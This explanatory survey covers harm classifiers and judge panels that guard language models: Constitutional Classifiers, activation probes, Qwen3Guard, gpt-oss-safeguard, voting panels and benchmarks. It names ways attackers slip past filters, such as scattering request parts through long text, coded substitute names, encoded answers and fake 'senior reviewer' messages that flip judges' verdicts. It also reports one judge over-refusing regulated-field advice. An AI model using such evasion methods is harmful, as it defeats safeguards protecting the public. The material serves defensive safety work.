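The next step, data augmentation, makes altered copies of each example that keep its meaning and therefore its label. The researchers translated examples into other languages, paraphrased them, changed the standing instructions preceding them, and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Classifiers trained with more kinds of alteration generally caught more attacks. They also added ordinary requests and answers from outside contractors, so that the training data would include plenty of text unrelated to weapons.

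More data did not always help. For an early version of the classifier, the researchers used a model to generate new attacks and supposedly harmless requests to go with them. They dropped this data from a later version because the supposedly harmless requests were too close to the restricted classes, which made the labels unreliable.

### Training the two classifiers

The researchers built both classifiers by fine-tuning language models, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. The input classifier takes a template containing the request and outputs its verdict as the next word. The researchers also trained it to block requests for encoded answers, because an output classifier might not be able to interpret such an answer without seeing the request.

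The output classifier's task is harder because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. The classifier gives a new score after every token, a word or part of a word that a language model handles as one unit. If any score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

The training label describes the whole answer, but the classifier has to judge it from the part written so far. For an answer of *T* tokens, the training process tries to minimise

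loss = λ × (next-token loss) − [ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*_T]

Here *q*ₜ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label after reading the first *t* tokens. If an answer is harmful, a score of 0.9 at one position adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The next-token loss measures how well the model still predicts text, and the constant λ sets its weight. This term keeps the model from losing too much of what it has already learned about language.

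In use, only the highest score so far matters, because the system can't undo a decision to stop. Training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token per answer. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers therefore shifted gradually from each token's own score to the highest score so far.

Both classifiers were more accurate when they gave the verdict as the next word. Sharma and colleagues still scored answers token by token because this made streaming simpler.

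The best classifiers started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Versions with safety training did worse, probably because they had already learned a different definition of harm. Such a model might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, while this constitution restricts it only when it relates to chemical weapons.

### Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

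A harmless exchange gets through only if neither classifier flags it, so the operator must set the two thresholds together. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could block at most 5% of single requests and add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations. On OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals, they could add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate.

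When the output classifier flags an answer, the user has already seen the beginning. To measure how often that beginning is harmful, the researchers ran the system on 10,000 answers to attacks. If a request had passed the input classifier but the output classifier flagged the answer, they cut the answer where the system would have stopped it. Another model judged that 117 of these shortened answers, or 1.17% of all the attacks, still contained harmful information. During one public test, a bug in the software around the classifier also let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag.

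The simplest response to a flagged answer is to stop it. The system could instead ask the model for a new answer and attach a warning to the request, like the advisory guard that Huang and colleagues built. They report that writing the warning takes less than 5% of the main model's computation and adds 2% to 10% to the total response time when harmful requests are about as common as in real use. This can let a harmless conversation continue, but a model that has already been misled by a disguised request may ignore the warning. A filter that works this way therefore has to run the classifier on the new answer before releasing it.

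### Judging the request and answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two weaknesses in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful request through a long, harmless text, which made the request hard for the input classifier to detect. They could also get the model to answer in metaphors or substitute names, which appeared harmless when the output classifier checked the answer without the request.

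Checking whether models agree would not help catch coded answers. If a user asks every model on a panel to use the same code, their answers may match as closely as uncoded ones would.

The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The classifier can spot scattered parts more easily once the model starts putting them together, and it can decode a substitute name more easily because it also sees the request that introduced it.

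The exchange classifier needed no special training because the team's existing input classifier worked well when given whole exchanges. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so running it over every answer increased the safeguard's compute use by about 50%.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier, which uses about a third as much computation, to check everything first. It passes suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier and does not refuse anything itself, so its false alarms use extra computation but don't block users.

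About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier. If running that classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the small one uses about 0.33 units on every exchange, and the large one adds an average of 0.10. The total of 0.43 units is less than half of what running the large classifier on every exchange would take. Newer models and other improvements brought the total reduction in compute to a factor of 5.4.

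A harmful exchange that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger one, so the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

### Reading the model's activations

The next version replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which needs even less computation. Activations are the internal numbers a language model uses to process text and choose the next token. The probe is itself a small classifier that detects patterns in these numbers. It adds very little work because the guarded model already computes them.

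The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a number *z*. This number, called a logit, becomes a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

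One odd token could set off a probe by mistake, so during training the researchers averaged the logits over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, that token alone would score above 0.99, but the average of −3.25 gives a score of about 0.04. In use, the system keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The researchers also had to deal with answers that start harmlessly. Suppose two answers have the same opening, but one later becomes harmful. If training labels every token according to the whole answer, the shared opening counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and the probe learns to give it a score of about 0.5. To prevent this, the researchers weighted each token's contribution to the loss:

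weight of token *t* = e^(*z*ₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(*z*/τ) over all scored tokens)

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged logit and τ is a constant, set to 1 in the paper. A token with a logit of −4 then counts about one-thousandth as much as one with a logit of 3. The probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, and training concentrates on the part that looks harmful. The weighting also penalises a confident false alarm heavily, which is useful because one flag is enough to stop an answer.

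In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a separate, external classifier. The system then combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges. The system needed about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier.

Unlike a blend of agreement and harm, this formula combines two estimates of harm, so a unanimous vote can't cancel out signs of danger.

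### One exchange through the pipeline

Suppose a novelist asks how an inspector would discover that a factory had been diverting a restricted chemical. The request is borderline because the policy forbids help with getting around controls but allows fiction that gives no such help. Suppose also that the final system consults the external classifier if the probe's score is above 0.30 and blocks the exchange if the combined score is above 0.50.

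| Text under review | Probe | External classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novelist's request | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | The model starts its answer |
| An inspector arrives and asks for the records | 0.08 | Not used | 0.08 | The answer continues |
| The purchase records don't match the stock | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.36 | The answer continues |
| A driver admits to unrecorded deliveries | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 | The answer continues |
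| In a later reply, the model starts to explain how to get false records past a real inspector | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | The system stops the reply |

For the mismatched records, the probe's score of 0.60 corresponds to a logit of about 0.41, and the external classifier's score of 0.15 corresponds to about −1.73. The weighted sum is about −0.56, which gives a combined score of 0.36. The probe alone would have stopped the story here, but the external classifier gave it a low score because the inspector catches the thief in the plot.

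Suppose the operator had asked three models the later question and all of them had given the same advice on false records. The combined score would still be 0.85, because the calculation does not depend on how many models gave the answer.

### Open guard models with a middle label

Many operators can't train their own classifier, so they use one that another developer has published. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The models come in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and anyone may download them. Their policy is much broader than Anthropic's and includes violence, self-harm, personal information, hate speech and copyright.

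Qwen3Guard classifies content as safe, unsafe or controversial. Controversial content is harmful in some products or under some policies but not in others. An operator can treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). If the novelist's story were classified as controversial, a homework helper for children could block it and a tool for fiction writers could release it, even if both used the same model.

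The team trained one version on more than 1.19 million requests and answers in many languages. Some examples came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat "how to make" as a sign of danger. Chat models rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated many of the harmful answers with base models, which have learned to predict text but not to behave as assistants. Many of the labels came from votes among several Qwen models.

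This version reads a complete request or answer and writes out its verdict. A streaming version scores each token as it arrives. To train it, the team needed to know where in an answer the harm begins, which the label for the whole answer does not show. They found the place as follows:

1. They cut the answer after each token and had several language models continue it in different ways.
2. If at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial, the cut-off text became a candidate.
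3. Another model judged the cut-off text without guessing what would come next.
4. The first token that met both conditions marked the start of the harm, and every later token got the same label as the whole answer.

Checking an opening without its continuations prevents the classifier from mistaking a harmless opening for a harmful one. If a request is dangerous enough, models may continue almost any opening in a harmful way. In use, the streaming version flags an answer only after two harmful tokens in a row, which avoids false alarms from a single token.

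### Policies supplied at run time

Anthropic's and Qwen's classifiers learn a policy during training, so a major change to it can mean retraining them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take the policy as input each time they are used. The operator writes the policy, which for a gaming forum could include rules about posts that discuss cheating, and supplies it with a piece of content. The model then reasons through the case in writing before giving a verdict.

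OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from differences between safe and unsafe examples, and it may infer the wrong ones. A model that is given the rules can apply a new exception immediately. If the operator in the earlier example decided to ban every account of false records, adding one sentence to the policy might be enough. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises on the wording and length of such policies.

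OpenAI says that this more flexible approach can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that reasoning takes time and computation. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, and then has a similar reasoning model judge that content. In some cases the reasoning model runs while the user is already reading the answer, which avoids a delay but means the answer can't be blocked before the user sees it.

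The written reasoning can help an operator find out why an answer was flagged, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied.

### Harmful requests with harmless replies

A model can respond to a harmful request in a harmless way. If someone asks how to hurt themselves, a reply that offers support and urges them to call a crisis line could do a lot of good. A guard that judges only the request would replace that reply with a standard refusal.

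Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, designed a guard called OutGuard to avoid this. It works with models that take images as well as text. Its training data separate four cases: ordinary replies to harmless requests, refusals of harmful requests, replies that warn the user against a harmful act, and replies that help with one. OutGuard should flag only the last.

The guard takes activations as input, as Anthropic's probe does. Li and Zhan plotted these activations and found that harmless requests were separate from harmful ones in every layer they showed, even when the model had refused the harmful request. A guard can therefore learn to recognise dangerous requests fairly easily without learning to tell a refusal from a harmful reply. To teach it that difference, Li and Zhan used other language models to label each example based on the reply.

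A harmful reply may contain only a few harmful words, so OutGuard learns to give more weight to the tokens most useful for the decision, then takes a weighted average of the tokens' activations. A separate classifier does this for each layer of the model, and a majority vote of the best classifiers determines the result. The vote uses only one model's activations, so it doesn't show whether other models would have written the same reply.

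### Keeping agreement out of the classifier

Anthropic's two systems each guard a single model, so there was no vote among models to withhold from the classifier. An operator who compares answers from several models has to keep the result from the harm classifier.

The classifier should receive the request and the answer but not the vote count, the agreement score or the names of the models. If most unanimous answers in the training data were harmless, a classifier that received the vote count could learn to lower its harm score whenever the models agreed. If it received model names, it could also learn to give lower scores to answers from a well-known model that wrote few of the harmful examples.

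The classifier can also pick up the vote from the answer's text. Products that combine several models' answers often include sentences about where the models agree, such as "All three models recommend this." The operator should remove these sentences before scoring the answer. To test whether the classifier is using the vote, the operator can score a sample of answers with and without them. If the scores differ, it is.

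The training data need harmful answers that every model gives and harmless answers on which models disagree. Without both, the classifier might learn that unusual text is harmful and ordinary text is safe, even if it never sees the vote count. Sharma and colleagues suspected a similar effect when their output classifier did surprisingly well on new kinds of attack. Some of the attacks had made Claude write worse answers, and the researchers thought the poor quality might have made these answers look suspicious. A fluent harmful answer that every model gives would not look suspicious for that reason.

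One solution is to balance the examples, as in this invented training set.

| | Harmful examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Models disagree | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A quarter of the examples are harmful whether or not the models agree, so agreement doesn't help predict the correct label. To find harmful answers that models agree on, the operator could send the same restricted requests to several models without safety training and keep the answers that match. Questions of taste, such as what colour to paint a bedroom, would produce plenty of harmless answers that differ.

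The classifier's base model should not be one of the voters, since it may repeat that voter's misjudgements. Starting from a version of the voter without assistant training, as Anthropic did, can remove shared habits of refusal, but not the gaps in knowledge that both versions have because they were trained on the same text.

The operator should also avoid training the voters on the classifier's verdicts. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to reward a small model for safe answers, then measured the result with other judges in case the model had learned to exploit the guard. This kind of training can make a model safer, but the model may still give some harmful answers because the guard misses them. The same guard would then miss those answers again if used as an output filter.

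### Guards from the same family as the models they judge

These requirements are hard to meet because developers usually build guards from their own models. Qwen's developers built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3 and used Qwen models to produce many of its labels. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard from its gpt-oss models. Sharma and colleagues tested prototype classifiers that came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers were guarding.

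An operator can choose a guard from a company that supplies none of the voters, but this may not help much, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also share many mistakes. The training examples can also link the classifier to a particular model. If one model writes most of the harmful answers, the classifier may be best at recognising that model's style.

Activation probes depend even more directly on the model they monitor, because their only input is its activations. If the model hasn't learned that some advice is dangerous, its activations may contain no sign of the danger. An attacker who can alter the model may also be able to alter its activations.

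Yet the probe worked well in combination with an external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from attack tests and found that the scores of the probe and an external classifier were less closely related than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with one external classifier also caught more attacks than combining two external classifiers. All of these components came from Anthropic's own models, so how a classifier processes an exchange can matter, as well as where the classifier came from. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same test data, which may make the results look better than they should, though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the external classifier.

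Probes are also less practical for a panel of models, because the operator would need a different probe for each voter and commercial services generally don't give customers access to activations. The operator could instead run every exchange through an openly available model that has no vote and attach the probe to that. This would separate the probe from the panel, but the probe would lose its main advantage because the operator would have to pay to run the extra model.

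The operator can test whether the classifier is independent enough by measuring its recall separately on harmful answers that all the voters gave and on those that only one gave. If it catches 90% of the answers from a single voter but only 60% of the unanimous ones, it shares some of the panel's weaknesses in recognizing harm, even if a different company built it. With 200 answers in each group, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the 90% figure and 7 for the 60% figure, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

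## Model votes inside the harm classifier

Even if an operator hides from the harm classifier whether the voting models agree, model votes can still affect its decisions. Developers often have several models vote on the labels for its training examples, and some replace the single classifier with a panel of models that votes on each verdict.

These votes are at least about whether the output is harmful. Three models that would all explain how to make a poison may still label the explanation as harmful when prompted to judge it. But a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the models share.

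Such mistakes are especially hard to notice on a yes-or-no question, because judges that misclassify a harmful answer all label it harmless and so agree with each other.

### Training labels decided by vote

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find harm hidden in the jargon of finance, medicine and law. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Answering a request for ways to obscure high haircuts could help someone mislead investors, but a classifier that doesn't recognize the term may not flag the request.

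The researchers had three models from different developers (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) label the examples. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of 13 categories of harm or "unharmful". The researchers kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category. If one model chose violence, another harassment and the third hate speech, they discarded the example, even though all three models had labeled it as harmful. This rule excluded 4.8% of the examples generated for the three fields.

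Choi and colleagues also dropped any example whose label contradicted its intended purpose. If GPT-4o had written a request to be harmful and two of the three judges called it harmless, they dropped the request. This prevents some wrong labels, but it also removes requests whose harm the judges can't recognise. One request in the data asks how to give an enema using nutrition solutions meant for a patient's veins. If two judges had not known this was dangerous, ExpGuard could not have learned from the example.

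The same three models supplied the initial labels for ExpGuard's 2,275 test examples. Experts then checked the financial examples but not the 1,311 medical and legal ones. A high score on those 1,311 shows that ExpGuard agrees with the models that labelled its training data. If the models share a mistake and ExpGuard has learned it, the test counts the mistake as a correct answer.

### Labels from a detailed written policy

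*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) uses disagreements between models about a label to look for gaps in the policy, instead of taking a vote. The policy has a separate document, called a constitution, for each type of harm. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines of criteria, exceptions and worked examples. When models applying it disagree about a conversation, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects.

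The researchers had three leading models and human annotators label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety test, using the same constitutions. The table shows how often three labellers disagreed about whether someone in the conversation intended harm.

| Type of harm | Three people: split labels per 1,000 conversations | Three models: split labels per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
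| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models. The annotators tended to assign a conversation to one category when it belonged in several. They also reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the written rules. The models judged each category separately, with the full rules in their input every time.

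Models can give unanimous labels because a rule is clear, even if the rule is wrong. Suppose the policy exempts all threats in fiction, and a user writes a story that threatens a real neighbour. Three models that follow the policy will all label the story harmless. They will also do so if the policy covers threats to real people but all three miss that the neighbour is real. In both cases, there is no disagreement to prompt a correction.

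Models seem to agree more when the rule is clearer. On a set of real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent to harass in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 with the constitution. This 57-fold drop was the largest in the study. The models were the same both times, so their shared training can't explain the drop.

However, some of the drop may come from the models flagging less, which gives them fewer chances to disagree. The constitution excludes many things that the paragraph would catch, such as insults aimed at fictional characters, and left as few as 16 cases of harassment in the sample.

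Three leading models still produced 191 disagreements under the constitutions. In most of those the researchers checked, the models relied on different passages of the same document, such as a rule against slurs and an exception for education. The method handles these cases best because the conflict is visible. Berlin and Swanda warn that models from the same company or generation may share biases that never show up as disagreement.

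### Nine judges with about two independent votes

A panel's size is a poor guide to how much independent judgement it contains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, on a task other than harm detection. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the most common choice among 100 people.

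Kohli used the same effective-votes formula that shows how few independent votes Liu's panels contain. It follows from the way correlation affects an average. If the errors of *k* judges each have variance σ² and an average correlation of φ (phi), the variance of the panel's average error is

(σ² / *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average of *n* independent judges would have variance σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the formula, and Kohli's average correlation of 0.391 then gives the panel's effective number of votes:

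*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Five judges already give 1.95, and the limit for a panel of any size with this correlation is about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of these (9.1%). On the other 22 of the 51 items, they split between the two wrong answers. If the only possible answers had been "harmful" and "harmless", the judges would have been unanimous and wrong on all 51.

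The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tests, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points below its best member. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, as it had on knowledge questions. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Choi and colleagues had asked their labelling models to reason this way to try to catch subtle risks.

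Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent judges was also close to 2 when the models chose the better of two chatbot answers, a task closer to judging harm.

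### Messages that sway a whole panel

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested how well panels of models judge harm. Six openly available models judged items from six safety datasets, and the panel flagged an item if at least four of them called it unsafe. When each model worked alone, the panel wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items. If the models had made mistakes independently, at the same individual error rates, the panel would have wrongly flagged only 8.6%. Voting still helped, because the average model wrongly flagged 36.4%.

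The researchers then asked each model to judge the items again after reading a message from six invented colleagues. In one version the colleagues all gave the wrong label, and in the other they all abstained. One item asked about the best way to gut a fish. All six models first called it safe, then changed their verdict after the colleagues called it unsafe.

| What the colleagues did | Harmless items wrongly flagged: average model | Harmless items wrongly flagged: panel | Harmful items missed: average model | Harmful items missed: panel |
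|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

The wrong label made the panel flag every harmless item but barely changed how much harm it missed. Hu and Qu calculate that the label had raised the models' individual false-alarm rates so far that a majority vote would have flagged almost everything even if the models' errors were independent.

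The effect was lopsided because, when the colleagues' label contradicted a model's earlier verdict, the model switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. These rates come from different mixtures of models and items, so the gap doesn't precisely measure any one model's bias. It does suggest that telling such a panel that other models found an answer acceptable would usually do less damage than a false warning.

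A message from a supposed senior reviewer was more dangerous. When the message labeled harmful content safe, Qwen2.5-7B changed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B changed 75.8%. Two other models changed about a third of theirs, and Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B changed none. A panel of three that included both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could therefore have released much of the harmful content its members had first identified.

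The colleagues existed only in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when real models debate. Most of the models were also small. Among four OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo changed every correct verdict on harmless items, while gpt-4.1-mini changed between 8% and 20% of them, depending on the dataset.

Telling Qwen2.5-7B to think independently restored only 44% of the verdicts it had changed. Hu and Qu suggest keeping the judges' contexts separate, which blocks the message altogether. An operator using a panel should collect every verdict before any judge sees another's opinion, a summary of the discussion or a note about which models agreed on the answer.

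### Vote counts as a measure of risk

The best evidence for voting on harm comes from *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The system gives a question and its answer to three small models, each of which replies 1 for harmful or 0 for safe, and it flags the answer if at least two reply 1. The researchers tested all 20 possible groups of three from a pool of six judges with 4 billion to 9 billion parameters each. The judges rated answers that five other models had given to 5,000 prompts, including ordinary, malicious and borderline ones.

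The share of answers that were harmful, averaged over the groups and the five models, rose with every additional vote, most sharply between one vote and two. An operator can therefore match the response to the number of votes, for example by recording answers with one vote, sending those with two to a stronger judge and blocking those with three. Agreement is useful here because each vote is a judgement about harm, so a high count makes the filter stricter, whereas agreement on the answer itself would make it more permissive.

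Chen and colleagues compared the mixed groups with three copies of Llama 3.1 and with Llama Guard 3, a single trained classifier. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate. The figures for mixed groups are medians across the 20 groups.

| Model that wrote the answers | Three different judges | Three copies of Llama 3.1 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% / 3.5% | 49.6% / 5.4% | 31.6% / 6.8% |
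| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% / 4.7% | 51.4% / 6.4% | 26.7% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% / 2.9% | 30.6% / 3.2% | 23.2% / 7.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% / 10.8% | 37.9% / 4.8% | 36.0% / 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% / 12.9% | 36.6% / 4.8% | 13.2% / 0.6% |

The mixed groups clearly beat Llama Guard on the two GLM models, with higher recall and fewer false alarms. The comparison with three copies of Llama is less clear, because in every row the group that caught more harm also raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues argue that the gain on the GLM models doesn't come just from flagging less, because a larger share of the flagged answers was harmful. But recall also fell, and a stricter threshold often raises that share and lowers recall too.

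The vote also missed many harmful answers. Even in the best row, the typical mixed group let through almost a third of them, and for phi-4 it let through more than three-quarters. A count of zero or one is therefore no evidence that an answer is fit for release. Chen and colleagues describe the system as a way to decide what to review first, not as a complete safeguard.

All these figures depend on labels from one much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers checked 100 of its labels against those of another leading model, and the two agreed on 99. Only nine of the 100 answers were harmful according to either model, so the check provides little evidence about errors on harmful answers. If the judges and Qwen3-235B missed the same harm, the judges' verdict counted as correct.

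### Panels agree less about advice than about violence

A panel is also more trustworthy for some types of harm than for others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge GPT-4o-mini's answers to two sets of questions. The first set asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The second concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

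The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to account for chance agreement. Like CAPA, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it estimates chance agreement from how often the judges gave each verdict, not from their accuracy. When the judges decided whether English answers were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the violent subjects and −0.04 for advice and decisions. Yet pairs of judges gave the same verdict on advice and decisions about 74% of the time.

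Those two results are compatible because most of the verdicts were "safe". Suppose two judges each pick "safe" at random 85% of the time. They will both pick "safe" on 72% of answers and both pick "unsafe" on about 2%, so they will agree on 74% without reading the answers. An operator who looked only at the raw agreement rate would think the panel fairly reliable.

Claude Haiku 4.5 caused much of the disagreement by calling most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model should not give it in regulated fields. The other judges mostly accepted the advice. A majority vote would have overruled Haiku every time, but the study had no reference labels to show which judges were right. That depends on whether the operator's policy allows such advice, which the judges' instructions did not specify. Berlin and Swanda's method would try to close this kind of gap with a new rule.

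ExpGuard's labelling models seldom gave three different answers, although they worked on finance, medicine and law. Their list of categories included unqualified professional advice. GPT-4o had also written each specialised request to be either harmful or harmless, even when jargon hid the harm. Real requests for advice may fall between the two.

Judges can also be inconsistent about what an answer leaves out. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original safe without that warning. The researchers found this judge better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. A panel of such judges could unanimously approve advice that needed a warning.

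### What expert labels add and cost

Experts can catch a mistake that every model on a panel makes if they know something the models don't. Several ExpGuard researchers who had worked in banking checked the financial test labels. Their agreement with the models, corrected for chance, was 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers, where 1 is perfect.

This supports the financial labels, but the experts were correcting labels that the models had already assigned, which may have made them more likely to agree. Choi and colleagues also treat the result as a reason to trust the medical and legal labels, which they lacked the resources to check. But a model's knowledge of financial terms such as "haircut" does not show that it knows which solutions are safe to use in an enema.

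People may also judge more independently than models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and draws their labels at random from each item's totals, so it could miss habits that particular annotators share.

Human labeling takes experts' time, and annotators need training whenever the policy changes. Berlin and Swanda's annotators struggled to apply long rules consistently even with the text available. The work also exposes people to disturbing material. Choi and colleagues warned their annotators in advance and let them stop at any time.

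An operator can save expert time by having experts label only a random sample of the examples on which the models were unanimous, since disagreements already attract attention. The experts should not see the models' verdicts until they have finished labeling. If they find no errors in 300 examples, the error rate among unanimous labels is probably below 1%. At the 9.1% error rate of Kohli's unanimous panels, they would find about 27 errors. At five minutes each, 300 examples would take 25 hours, compared with about 4,900 hours for all 58,928 examples in ExpGuard. Most of the sample should come from unanimous "harmless" labels, because the classifier learns from those to let similar answers through.

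## Benchmarks: how well harm classifiers work

A benchmark tests a harm classifier on requests or answers that already have labels. The tester runs each one through the classifier, turns the score into a verdict at a fixed threshold, and compares the verdict with the label. This gives recall and the false-positive rate, and usually two more figures. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are actually harmful, and F1 combines precision with recall:

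F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is convenient for ranking classifiers, but it can hide differences that matter to an operator. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a threshold of 0.5 gives a precision of 67% (90 correct flags out of 135) and an F1 of 0.77. A threshold of 0.8 gives a precision of 89% (70 out of 79) and an F1 of 0.78. Despite the similar F1 scores, the filter releases three times as many harmful answers at the higher threshold.

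The tester should choose the threshold without looking at the test results. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a guard for answers, uses one decision rule for every dataset, because no one can predict which dataset the next request in a real product will resemble. Its developers found that choosing a separate threshold for each dataset would have inflated the average F1 by about three points. To check whether the single rule was tailored to the test data, they also chose it on half of each dataset and scored it on the other half. The average F1 was 83.3 out of 100, compared with 83.6 when they chose and scored it on the same data.

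Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reports that three models with AUCs of about 0.81 performed visibly differently when few false alarms were allowed. Ray therefore recommends stating a concrete target, such as missing at most 5% of violations while blocking at most 10% of harmless actions.

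### When harmful answers are rare

Suppose a service produces a million answers, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. The classifier catches 95 harmful answers and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 54 is correct. On a benchmark the same classifier would look nearly perfect, because benchmarks contain far more harmful examples. The formula for precision shows why:

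precision = (*p* × recall) / [*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate]

The table holds recall at 95% and the false-positive rate at 0.5% and varies only *p*, the share of examples that are harmful. The top two rows use the shares that *HaloGuard 2.0* gives for two public sets of answers. The third uses the share from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), a study of seven openly available models in which 1,535 of 41,944 answers were harmful.

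| Set of answers | Share harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 99.6% | 0.97 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 97.4% | 0.96 |
| Answers from seven models | 3.7% | 87.8% | 0.91 |
| The invented service | 0.01% | 1.9% | 0.04 |

Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system handles flagged answers. If the model generates a new answer each time, one user in 200 waits a little longer. If a human reviews every flagged answer, the reviewer reads 53 harmless answers for each harmful one.

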